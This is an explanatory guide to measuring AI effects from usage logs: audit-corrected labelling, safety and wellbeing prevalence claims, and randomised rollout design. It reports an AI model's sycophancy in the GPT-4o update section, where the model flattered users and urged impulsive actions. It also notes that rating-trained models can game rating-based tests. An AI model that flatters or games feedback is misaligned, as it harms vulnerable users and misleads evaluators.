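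Reviewing the flagged conversations is much more efficient. About 15% of them are truly harmful in the first month and about 8% in the second. A team that reviewed 1,000 flagged conversations from each month would estimate confirmed harm at about 0.18% of all conversations in the first month (95% interval 0.15% to 0.21%) and 0.09% in the second (0.07% to 0.11%). Those 2,000 reviews would be enough to show that confirmed harm had roughly halved.

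This method leaves out whatever the classifier misses, which can be a lot. Farahat's model rarely labelled an on-site job as remote, so checking the postings it flagged would have found almost no errors, yet it missed 55% of the remote jobs. The jobs it missed also paid about 8% more than the ones it caught, because they tended to mention remote work once in a long posting. Reviewers therefore need to read unflagged cases too. In the harm example, only about one unflagged conversation in 5,000 is harmful, so they should sample most heavily where misses are likely, such as just below the classifier's threshold, and then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

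### How the question changes the answer

Labels also depend on the analyst's question. In Clio, Claude answers every question even when a conversation offers little evidence, which is especially misleading when the question is about problems. According to Anthropic's guidance, if an analyst asks for a critique of every conversation, Claude will find something to criticise even where it behaved well, and ordinary conversations will end up in clusters that describe problems. The guidance recommends adding an explicit "nothing notable" option or first using a separate classifier to select the conversations worth asking about.

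Cluster names can also exaggerate. The prompts that generate them include a slight preference for clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour. This helps the tool find real harms but makes ordinary behaviour sound worse. According to the guidance, a correct answer without caveats may appear as "overconfidence", and agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". The names also tend to reflect the most worrying conversations in a cluster rather than typical ones. This is another reason to measure how common a harm is with fixed categories, not clusters.

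Small changes in a question's wording can move conversations from one category to another. When three outside research groups used the tool this year, they tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations and check the answers. Anthropic (2026) reports that some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's own traffic, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Nobody could read the Claude conversations to find the mistakes. Anthropic removed all results for one question from the Oxford group's data because it strongly suspected that the prompt was badly phrased. A labeller that passes a test on one set of conversations may therefore need another test on the set it will label.

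*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found similar effects. Ambiguity in the concept and cues about prestige each shifted labels by 12–13 points, and context shifted them by 69–85 points. Errors from prestige cues could differ between groups if one group's transcripts mention well-known employers more often.

The standard for "good enough" varies even more. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 AI judges, each a combination of model and prompt, with workers who had experience in the relevant occupation. The workers found 61.1% of 4,501 AI responses acceptable without edits, while the judges' figures for the same responses ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. Most judges were reasonably good at predicting which of two responses a worker would prefer, so they could be useful for comparing responses to the same task. But a claim such as "AI completes 60%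 of tasks acceptably" could depend almost entirely on which judge was used. Only one worker rated each response, so some of the disagreement about individual responses comes from the workers, but ordinary noise in their ratings can't explain a range this wide.

### Failures that users do not report

A company could avoid some of these problems by counting complaints, corrections and other signs of dissatisfaction from users, but *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) suggests that this would miss most failures. Potts and Sudhof had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. It labelled 63% of them as containing a failure. In 79% of those failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Another 12% were clearly visible, and the other 9% were mixed.

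The most common type was the "walkaway", in which the conversation ends abruptly without explanation. Another was the "silent mismatch", in which the AI gives a plausible answer to a different question from the one the user meant. In the "confidence trap", the user accepts a wrong answer because the AI states it confidently.

These percentages also come from model-assigned labels, and there are reasons to doubt the exact figures. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of labels when both worked from the same short report of signals in the conversation, but on only 86% when they read the transcripts themselves. Sharing a report makes agreement easier, and agreement doesn't show that either model is right. A walkaway is also hard to distinguish from a satisfied user, who may leave just as abruptly. And 63% of the conversations contain a single user message, which gives the user no chance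 to object. Among longer conversations, the invisible share was 50%.

Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the same opening messages. Failures fell from 41.7% to under 10%, which is encouraging. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but that was almost inevitable because no user saw the new answers.

Even if users complained about half of all failures, complaints would be a poor measure of success, especially if that share varies. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often tell that code doesn't work. A complaint rate would therefore make coding look worse than creative writing even if both failed equally often. Comparisons between model versions could be biased in the same way. Suppose an old model fails in 30 of every 100 sessions and users object to 15 of those failures. A new model fails in 25,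 but its mistakes are harder to spot, so users object to only 8. Complaints would fall by almost half even though failures fell by only a sixth.

### Correcting labels with an audit sample

The most reliable remedy is to check a random subset of cases by a better method and use the errors found there to correct the rest. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned this old idea into a general method for machine-learning labels. To estimate an average:

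Corrected average = average label over all sessions + average of (audited value − label) over the audited sessions

Suppose a company has a million sessions with an assistant. Its labelling model estimates that the average task took 20 minutes with AI and would have taken 100 minutes without it, a saving of 80 minutes. The company then times 500 randomly chosen sessions from start to finish, including any checking outside the chat, and finds that they took 30 minutes longer on average than the model estimated. The corrected saving is 80 − 30 = 50 minutes.

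The standard error is √(variance of the labels ÷ number of labelled sessions + variance of the corrections ÷ number of audited sessions). If the labelled savings and the corrections both have a standard deviation of 60 minutes, this is √(60² ÷ 1,000,000 + 60² ÷ 500) = 2.7 minutes. The 95% interval runs from about 45 to 55 minutes. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 500 audited sessions, so labelling another million sessions would barely narrow the interval.

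The model's labels still make the estimate more precise. If the audited savings have a standard deviation of 80 minutes, the 500 audited sessions alone would give an interval from 43 to 57 minutes. Matching the corrected estimate's precision without any labels would take almost 900 audits.

The method makes no assumptions about how good the labeller is, but it does make some about the audit. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, list three:

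- The audited sessions come from the same population as the rest. If busy people decline to have their work timed, the correction describes the less busy ones.
- Nobody has trained the labeller on the audited sessions, which would make its errors look smaller there than elsewhere. Ludwig and colleagues suggest using audited cases to choose a model and prompt as well, in which case it is safer to keep a separate batch for the correction.
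- The information that the labeller needs is available for every session.

The audited values also have to be right, so auditors should not know the result the study is testing or which version of the AI produced a session. When a reader in Farahat's study could see salaries, the link between pay and the reader's judgement of whether a job was remote was about three times as steep as when salaries were hidden, although Farahat calls this evidence suggestive rather than conclusive.

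#### How much the labels help

Ludwig and colleagues tested the correction on descriptions of bills in the US Congress, which trained people had already sorted by topic. In each sample of 5,000 bills, they used only 250 of the human labels to correct the models' labels. The uncorrected results were often substantially biased, while the corrected ones were reliably close to the truth and more precise than results from the 250 human labels alone. Using 125 human labels gave similar results.

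Lyu and Thompson gained almost no precision from the same approach. Their judges' scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual workers' ratings, which limits the possible reduction in the standard error to about 4%. The results probably differ because trained readers can largely agree on whether a bill concerns defence, while one worker's opinion of a draft is hard to predict.

Poor labels can make the basic method less precise than the audit alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adjusting how much the estimate relies on the labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many cases to check in an audit, and warns that planners who treat model labels as true will choose samples that are too small.

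#### Auditing a comparison

To compare two groups, the company needs to audit both. In the first example, an audit would show that the labelled rate was 5 points too high before the update and 9 points too high afterwards. Subtracting that 4-point difference from the measured rise of 4 points correctly leaves no improvement. If the company had audited only the earlier sessions and subtracted 5 points from both rates, it would still have found a false improvement of 4 points.

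Estimating a change between periods takes more auditing than estimating a single average. With 500 audited sessions in each period, the 95% interval for the change would extend about 4.4 points either side of zero, so a real gain of 4 points couldn't be ruled out. With 2,000 in each, it would extend about 2.2 points either side.

*Efficient Inference for Distributional Treatment Effects with Partially Observed Outcomes* (Hirata, Byambadalai and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to randomised comparisons of AI models in which people rate only some of the responses. For example, the company can audit more of the low-scoring responses, as long as every kind of response in both groups has some chance of selection and the analysis accounts for those chances. The extended method also estimates changes in the share of very poor responses, which an average can hide.

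An audit can go out of date even if the labeller hasn't changed. Suppose true success later rises to 80%, with the original sensitivity of 95% and specificity of 80%. The labeller now wrongly rejects 4 sessions in 100 and wrongly passes 4, so it reports the correct figure of 80%. Subtracting the old error of 5 points would give 75%, while the Rogan–Gladen formula gives (0.80 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ 0.75 = 80%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the formula because it remains valid when the true rate changes, as long as the labeller's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. But after the update in the first example, when the labeller passes more failures, the formula with the old specificity gives 65% instead of the correct 60%. A new audit after every model change avoids both problems.

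### What an audit cannot check

Audits work best on facts. A reviewer can run the code, count the hours worked or look up whether the customer complained again. Anthropic compared its classifier's labels for Claude Code sessions with separate records of what happened in them, and more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes, Anthropic reports. (This figure alone doesn't show how many sessions with code changes the classifier missed.)

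Other labels have no agreed right answer. Careful people may disagree about whether a user felt frustrated or whether Claude was too agreeable. An audit can make such labels match the judgments of a particular group of reviewers, which is useful if readers of the study know who the reviewers were and what instructions they followed.

The time an AI-assisted task would have taken without AI has a right answer, but it is a counterfactual, so an auditor who reads the transcript can only replace the model's estimate with a human one. In the example of the million sessions, the company measured the time with AI but kept the model's estimate of 100 minutes without it. If those tasks would have taken 70 minutes, the true saving is 20 minutes, not 50. Auditing 50,000 sessions instead of 500 would narrow the interval to between 49.5 and 50.5 minutes, but the estimated saving would still be 30 minutes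 too high.

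## Safety and wellbeing claims drawn from usage logs

Safety and wellbeing claims drawn from usage logs are usually that harmful use is rare, that a new safeguard reduced harm, or that people are better off for using the product. Each can be wrong even when the labels are perfect and the figures are accurate, because the claims are about people and the logs describe only conversations.

### "Harmful use is rare"

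OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), from October of that year, estimates how often ChatGPT's users show signs of serious distress.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

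Even a rate of 0.15% amounts to more than a million people a week, because ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Zeff's *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). One person can show several signs, so adding the rows together could count the same person more than once.

A rate per message depends on how much people write about other topics. Suppose 100,000 people each send 20 messages in a week, and 150 of them each send 4 messages about suicide. That is 0.15% of users and 600 ÷ 2,000,000 = 0.03% of messages. If everyone starts using the chatbot for work as well and sends 40 messages, with the same 600 about suicide, the rate per message halves to 0.015% even though nobody is less distressed. The rate per user stays at 0.15%.

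OpenAI's two suicide figures also count different things. The user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. We therefore can't compare the two to learn how often a distressed person returns to the subject.

The share of users who show signs of suicidal intent depends on the period measured. If the share is 0.15% a week, the yearly share of a fixed set of users could range from 0.15%, if the same people show signs every week, to 52 × 0.15% = 7.8%, if they are different people every week. The true share is presumably somewhere in between, but we can't narrow the range using the weekly figure alone.

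The rate also changes with the user base. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so it gained about 300 million in six months. Suppose 0.20% of the original 500 million showed signs of suicidal intent, but only 0.067% of the 300 million new users did, because they mostly wanted help with homework. The overall rate would fall from 0.20% to 0.15%, even though the number of users showing these signs rose from 1 million to 1.2 million.

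None of these figures is a rate for the whole population. Suppose a country has 10 million adults, and 4 million of them use a chatbot in a given week. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal intent, that is 6,000 people, or 0.06% of adults. The share of adults who are suicidal could be far higher, because the log has no data on the 6 million non-users, and many users would never mention such thoughts to a chatbot. If users became more willing to confide in it, the measured rate would rise even if the number of suicidal people stayed the same.

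Prevalence also can't show whether the chatbot causes distress or relieves it. Suppose 1,500 of a million users are suicidal in a given week and the log identifies all of them. The chatbot is protecting people if 1,800 would have been suicidal without it, and harming them if 1,200 would have been, but the log looks the same in both cases. Distressed people may also seek chatbots out. A 12-month study of adults in four countries found that loneliness may lead people to chatbots and that chatbot use may then deepen it (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*).

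OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially as its definitions and methods improve. For harms this rare, a slight change in how often a classifier flags harmless messages can outweigh a real trend. Other harms may not trigger a classifier. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Long-term Measurements* that some risks become visible only across many sessions. For example, each time a user mentions low mood might look ordinary, even as the mentions become unusually frequent.

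A company can use its logs to estimate what share of users wrote something in a given week that its classifier flagged as a warning sign. That is enough to justify building crisis features. To claim that harm is rare, the company would also need to survey random samples of users and non-users with a standard questionnaire, and follow up consenting users to find out how many later needed emergency care.

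### Counts of published incidents

The number of harm cases that developers and journalists publish is not a reliable measure of safety, because it depends on what share of incidents someone detects and what share of those someone discloses, as well as on how many occur. Suppose a developer has 100 incidents in one year, detects 20% of them and publishes half of those, for a total of 10 published cases. The next year it has 60 incidents, detects 60% of them and publishes three quarters of those, for a total of 27. Its published count nearly triples, although incidents fall by 40%.

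Comparisons between companies have the same problem. OpenAI's mental-health estimates led to headlines citing a million people a week, while a rival that never searched for such conversations would have had no estimate to publish. Some types of harm are also easier to detect than others. A death may lead to a lawsuit, but it usually goes unreported when a user gradually stops calling friends.

A count of incidents is more informative if the developer also reports how much traffic it checked, how each case was found and which cases it must disclose. The developer can estimate the share of incidents it detects by planting known test cases in its monitoring system, although real incidents may be harder to detect than planted ones.

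### "The new safeguard reduced harm"

Suppose the support firm finds that agents pasted customers' medical details into its AI assistant 400 times in a month. It adds a warning, and the next month the log shows 100 cases, a fall of 75%. The other 300 cases might break down like this:

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| The month was quieter, so they would not have arisen anyway | 30 |
| Agents left the details out | 120 |
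| Agents pasted the details into another chatbot on their phones | 90 |
| Agents abbreviated the details, and the classifier missed them | 60 |

The warning reduced exposure in the second month by 32%, from the 370 cases there would have been without it to 250 (100 + 90 + 60). That figure may overstate the benefit, because 90 of the remaining cases moved to a product that the firm doesn't control. The firm could find some of them by asking a random sample of agents, in confidence, which other tools they use.

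For example, OpenAI's October announcement claims that a new version of GPT-5 reduced undesired responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. An undesired response is one that doesn't fully comply with OpenAI's written guides to good behaviour in these conversations, so the score doesn't measure what happened to users. It partly reflects how well the model has learned the guides, because OpenAI also uses them to train the model.

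Around the same time, OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks, and rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Rerouting changes which conversations each model receives, so a model's results before and after may cover different kinds of conversation.

OpenAI also had clinicians compare the new model's responses to difficult conversations with those of the older GPT-4o. The clinicians found 39–52% fewer undesired responses, though they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. On an automated test of more than 1,000 hard mental-health conversations, compliant responses rose from 27% to 92%, so non-compliant ones fell by 89%. For mental-health emergencies, the estimated improvement is therefore 39%, 65% or 89%, depending on the conversations, the judge and the older model used for comparison. All three estimates show an improvement,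 so the responses probably did get better, but OpenAI's figures don't measure whether fewer people came to harm.

Labels can also shift because a new chatbot model words its answers differently. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to label how chatbots respond to vulnerable users. The labelling model found only 29–34% of the responses that humans had labelled as pushing back, setting a boundary or referring the user to outside help. If an update made a chatbot's referrals more formulaic and so easier to recognise, measured referrals would rise even if the chatbot referred no more people than before.

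A test of single conversations can miss gradual changes. Chu and colleagues also studied 110 people who talked weekly to a chatbot running GPT-4.1 for four weeks. The chatbot asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions over that time.

The firm could test its warning by showing it to a random half of its agents. Withholding a suicide safeguard from half of users would be hard to defend, but a company could randomly assign users to one of two versions that experts consider equally safe. A month later, it could ask consenting users whether they had contacted a doctor, a crisis line or a friend.

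### A randomised test of the wrong outcome

Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but researchers still have to measure the right thing. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. ChatGPT flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and described the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

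Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, an experiment that gives a new version to some users and compares them with the rest. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of responses, and usage patterns. The results suggested that people liked the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release process included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well.

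The A/B test may well have measured correctly which version users preferred. But people often like agreement, so a good rating doesn't show whether an answer was helpful or flattering. The update had also added thumbs ratings as a training signal, and a model trained to earn a thumbs-up will tend to do well in a test that counts thumbs-ups, whether or not it has become more useful.

The length of a study also matters. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's admission that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment with 2,028 UK adults. The researchers altered a model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning warm, personal and geared towards forming a bond. They randomly assigned each participant a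 version to talk to every weekday. In the first session, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided building a relationship. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Yet people assigned to the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average over the month. A one-day test would have overestimated the lasting appeal of the warmer model and probably missed much of the attachment.

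Small tests are also bad at detecting rare harms. Suppose an update doubles the weekly risk of a serious crisis from 1 in 10,000 users to 2 in 10,000. If 50,000 people get the update and 50,000 don't, the company should expect 10 crises in the first group and 5 in the second over one week, a gap that could easily be chance. Among 500 million weekly users, the same update would cause 50,000 extra crises every week.

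OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and block launches over behavioural problems even when A/B results look good. An A/B test could also include outcomes that flattery is less likely to improve, such as whether users who acted on the model's advice regret it a month later, or whether independent reviewers consider the advice sound.

### "People are better off for using it"

Logs can show that people come back, talk for a long time and thank the chatbot, but people also do these things with some products that don't help them. In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied the emotional effects of ChatGPT through a platform analysis and a randomised trial.

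In the platform analysis for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to find emotional cues, such as affectionate language or requests for support. They also tracked about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most of these users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but a few triggered them in more than half of their conversations, which an average across all users would hide.

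Emotional cues became more common over time for some heavy users and less common for others. Phang and colleagues say they can't tell whether the model's behaviour or events in people's lives caused these changes.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the revised analysis of a trial that recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed it. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, but participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum.

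| Comparison | Randomised? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text, neutral voice or engaging voice | Yes | No significant effects in the revised analysis |
| Personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations | Yes | No significant effects in the revised analysis |
| More or less time with the chatbot | No | People who used it more had worse outcomes |
| Before and after the four weeks | No | People were less lonely but socialised less |
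| Using a chatbot or not using one | Not tested | None |

The link between heavy use and loneliness has attracted the most attention, but it is a correlation. Heavy use may make people lonelier, or lonelier people may talk to ChatGPT for longer. Heavy use was also associated with signs of emotional dependence in both the platform data and the trial, but people chose how much to use ChatGPT in both, so neither shows whether heavy use caused the dependence.

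An earlier version of the trial paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), shows how an analysis can weaken a randomised comparison. It found that voice users were less lonely than text users after controlling for time spent. But participants could talk for longer than the required five minutes, so the time they spent may have depended on which chatbot version they were assigned. Phang and colleagues report that the most common assignment among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set topic.

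Controlling for something the treatment changes can introduce bias. Suppose voice has no effect on loneliness but adds two minutes to everyone's daily conversation time, and lonely people talk for two minutes a day longer than others. With text, people who aren't lonely talk for 4 minutes and lonely people for 6. With voice, the figures are 6 and 8. Among people who talk for 6 minutes, all the text users are lonely and none of the voice users are, so voice appears to prevent loneliness. Comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text avoids this error.

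The trial can't show whether ChatGPT makes people better or worse off, because every participant used it. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) notes this gap and finds little research that compares using a chatbot with not using one. More than 60% of recruits didn't finish, so random assignment protects the comparison between modes only if similar kinds of people dropped out of each group.

### Trials that change how much people use AI

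Newer trials come closer to testing the claim. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a random half of their French participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. Those asked to talk to AI became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group, and ate dinner alone more often. Osmonbekov's *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (2026) reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that the AI group rated its conversations as more pleasant than the control group did. If the researchers had measured only how pleasant the conversations were, they would have reached the opposite conclusion.

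The trial estimates the effect of being asked to discuss personal matters with AI more often. People who choose to do so might react differently, and the control group could still use AI. A statistically significant result could also be small. The trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), describes a planned sample large enough to detect effects as small as 0.06 standard deviations.

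A November 2026 trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested the opposite change. In it, 306 people gave up AI for 14 days and 319 did so for one day. Loneliness fell more in the 14-day group (β = −0.099, p = 0.028), and social interaction rose. This supports the French result, but the evidence on loneliness is not very strong. Because participants gave up every use of AI, some of the extra contact may have come from asking colleagues for help instead of a chatbot.

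Other trials found neither harm nor benefit. Kirk and colleagues found that four weeks of conversations with AI did not discernibly improve psychosocial health compared with a single conversation in a parallel trial. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week study of 296 new students in which chatting with a supportive AI "friend" reduced loneliness no more than writing one sentence a day in a journal. Texting a randomly chosen fellow student did reduce loneliness.

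*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared the companion chatbot Replika with word games. The 21-day trial of 183 participants found no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). But a trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about 0.4 standard deviations, nearly seven times the threshold in the French plan. The null result is therefore compatible with a small harm or benefit.

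Some uses do seem to help. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), a single session with a chatbot designed to help people rethink their beliefs about a breakup reduced their distress. The control group only filled in questionnaires, so writing about the breakup without a chatbot might have helped just as much. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found that companion apps relieve loneliness, but its evidence concerns relief shortly after use. A month of regular use could still leave people with less company, even if each conversation makes them feel better that evening.

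The evidence so far counts against the general claim that personal conversations with chatbots reduce loneliness over several weeks. It doesn't rule out benefits from specialised tools, and these trials weren't designed to test for other benefits, such as faster learning or better medical advice.

A company could test its own product by randomly encouraging some consenting users to use it more or less, or by comparing users with a long-term holdout group. It should measure loneliness, time with friends and life satisfaction by survey. The French researchers did their study without seeing any conversations. Having a model infer loneliness from what people type would be cheaper, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that such scores are weak approximations.

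## Randomised rollouts: how to design them and what they have found

A firm that introduces an AI assistant in stages can use a lottery to decide who gets it first. Suppose the support firm gives access to 500 of its 1,000 agents, chosen at random, and asks the other 500 to wait three months. The two groups will have roughly the same experience, motivation and skill. If their output then differs by more than chance would produce, the offer of the assistant caused the difference. A randomised trial can still mislead if it is too small or if the people who value AI most refuse to take part.

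### What to randomise

The firm could randomise individual tickets, agents, teams or weeks. If it randomises tickets, every agent works both with and without the assistant, so differences between fast and slow agents cancel out and the trial needs fewer people. This works well for outcomes confined to a single ticket, such as minutes spent, but not when effects carry over to other tickets. If agents learn a quicker way to handle refunds from the assistant, they will also use it on tickets where the assistant is off, and the trial will understate the benefit.

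Randomising workers captures learning and other effects that build up over months. For example, *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-month experiment across several industries. Half of the 7,137 workers got access to an AI tool inside the software they already used for email, documents and meetings.

Randomising whole teams or weeks makes sense when one agent's assistant affects another agent's work, but it usually requires a much larger or longer trial.

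### Access, use and encouragement

Of the 500 agents with access, 40% use the assistant. Those 200 resolve 60 tickets a week on average and the other 300 resolve 45, so the whole group averages 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 45 = 51. The 500 agents without access average 48.6, so the effect of access is 2.4 tickets a week.

It is tempting to compare the 200 users with the 500 agents who had no access, which gives a gap of 11.4 tickets. But the users chose to use the assistant, so this brings back the self-selection that the lottery removed. Dividing the effect of access by take-up avoids the problem:

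Effect on users = effect of access ÷ take-up = 2.4 ÷ 0.4 = 6

The 300 agents who ignored the offer contribute nothing to the gap, so all of it comes from the 200 users. The group resolves 500 × 2.4 = 1,200 extra tickets, or 6 per user.

This calculation assumes that the offer affects output only through use of the assistant, which economists call the exclusion restriction. Suppose the firm also gives everyone offered access a day of training, which raises their output by one ticket a week whether or not they use the assistant. The gap becomes 3.4 tickets, and dividing by 0.4 gives 8.5 instead of 6. The 3.4 is still a correct estimate of the combined effect of offering access and training, which may be enough for a firm that always plans to offer both.

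Simple division also requires that nobody in the other group uses the assistant. If 10% of them borrow a colleague's login, the firm should divide by the difference in take-up between the groups, which is 30 percentage points. The result then applies to the agents who used the assistant because of the lottery, assuming that the offer didn't put anyone off using it.

If everyone already has the assistant, the firm can encourage a random half to use it more, as the researchers in the French loneliness trial did with personal conversations. Suppose weekly reminders raise take-up from 40% to 55%, and agents who get them resolve 0.6 more tickets on average than agents who don't. The average effect on the agents whom the reminders persuaded is 0.6 ÷ 0.15 = 4 tickets. This figure doesn't measure the effect on the 40% who would have used the assistant anyway. A reminder is a safer encouragement than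 a training day because it is less likely to improve anyone's work by itself.

A company with a large user base can instead launch a feature to nearly everyone and keep a small holdout group without it. It must decide whether the holdout group keeps the previous model or loses AI altogether. If the group loses AI, the company also needs to survey its members to find out how many switch to a rival chatbot. A year-long holdout can reveal slow effects that a two-week A/B test would miss, but it denies people a product that may help them, which matters when deciding whether to make holdouts mandatory.

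### Outcome and duration

AI can change an outcome measure without making anyone more productive. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, found that when programmers could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour of work but took longer to finish their tasks. A trial that counted lines of code would have shown a large gain. Counting pull requests, the bundles of changes that programmers submit for review, has a similar weakness, because people can split the same work into more of them.

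Support agents can likewise close more tickets by closing them before fixing the problem, so the firm could count only tickets that the customer doesn't reopen within two weeks. It should take this count from the ticketing system, which covers all 1,000 agents, and use the assistant's log only to measure take-up.

The trial should last as long as the period the claim covers. In the first few weeks, agents are still learning to use the assistant and may be slower or keener than usual. A long trial gives them time to get used to it, but it also gives the vendor time to change the model. The firm can ask the vendor to keep the model fixed, or at least record the date of each update and report results from before and after it.

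### Sample size

Before starting, the firm should calculate the smallest effect that it could reliably detect. For two equal groups, the usual formula is:

Smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × standard deviation × √(2 ÷ people per group)

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% when there is no effect, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the stated size. Suppose weekly tickets have a standard deviation of 15, which is more cautious than the 10 used earlier. With 500 agents in each group, the smallest detectable effect is 2.8 × 15 × √(2 ÷ 500) = 2.7 tickets. The true effect of access is 2.4 tickets, so the trial has only about a 72% chance of detecting it.

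Adjusting for agents' past output can make smaller effects detectable, because much of the variation between agents exists before the trial. The firm already has the records it needs. If an agent's output in the previous quarter has a 0.7 correlation with output during the trial, the adjustment multiplies the standard deviation by √(1 − 0.7²) = 0.71. The smallest detectable effect falls to about 1.9 tickets, and the chance of detecting an effect of 2.4 tickets rises to about 94%. Getting the same improvement without the adjustment would take nearly twice as many agents.

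Even then, the estimate of the effect on users is imprecise. If it is 6 tickets, the 95% interval runs from 2.7 to 9.3, because dividing by 0.4 also makes the margin of error 2.5 times as large.

Low take-up greatly increases the number of agents needed. If only 20% of agents used the assistant and still gained 6 tickets each, the average effect of access would be 1.2 tickets, and the firm would need four times as many agents to detect it. Detecting the 0.6-ticket effect in the encouragement example would take about 10,000 agents, even after adjusting for past output. Encouragement therefore suits an AI company with millions of users better than a single support desk.

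A small holdout group makes effects harder to detect because its average is less certain. If the firm held back only 100 agents, the smallest detectable effect after adjustment would rise from 1.9 to 3.2 tickets. At a company with a million users, a 1% holdout contains 10,000 people, which is enough to detect effects on many outcomes but not on rare harms.

### A plan fixed in advance

An analyst who tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one false effect. Checking the results every week and stopping as soon as they look good also produces false effects. Before it sees any results, the firm should therefore write down its main outcome, the end date, the rules for excluding people and any groups it will analyse separately. For example, it could decide to report new and experienced agents separately, with two years in the job as the cutoff.

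A public registry lets outsiders check a trial's plan. The registration for a trial of AI in patent drafting, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), lists the outcomes and the five criteria for scoring drafts. It also gives a planned maximum of 350 participants but leaves the smallest detectable effect blank. That figure would have been useful because the trial ended up with 133 participants.

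### When agents share a queue

So far, the example assumes that one agent's assistant doesn't affect anyone else. Suppose instead that all 1,000 agents take tickets from one queue, that customers send 48,600 tickets a week, and that the agents already resolve all of them. The 500 agents with access speed up and resolve 51 tickets each, or 25,500 in total. That leaves 23,100 for the other 500 agents, or 46.2 each.

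The trial shows a gap of 4.8 tickets, and dividing by take-up gives an effect of 12 tickets for those who use the assistant. But the desk still resolves 48,600 tickets in total, the same as before, and that won't change if the firm gives everyone the assistant.

The assistant may still be useful here, since customers might get faster replies or the firm might need fewer agents, but tickets per agent can't measure these benefits when the number of tickets is fixed. Interference can also hide a benefit. If users pass on what they learn from the assistant to colleagues without it, those colleagues improve too and the gap between the two groups shrinks.

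The firm can avoid most interference by giving each team its own queue and randomising whole teams. Agents in the same team tend to resemble one another, though, because they share a manager and a type of customer, so 20 agents from one team provide less information than 20 from different teams. The variance of the estimate rises by a factor of:

1 + (team size − 1) × correlation within teams

With 50 teams of 20 and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so the 1,000 agents provide only about as much information as 510 independent ones. The smallest detectable effect rises from 1.9 to about 2.6 tickets, so the firm could no longer reliably detect an effect of 2.4.

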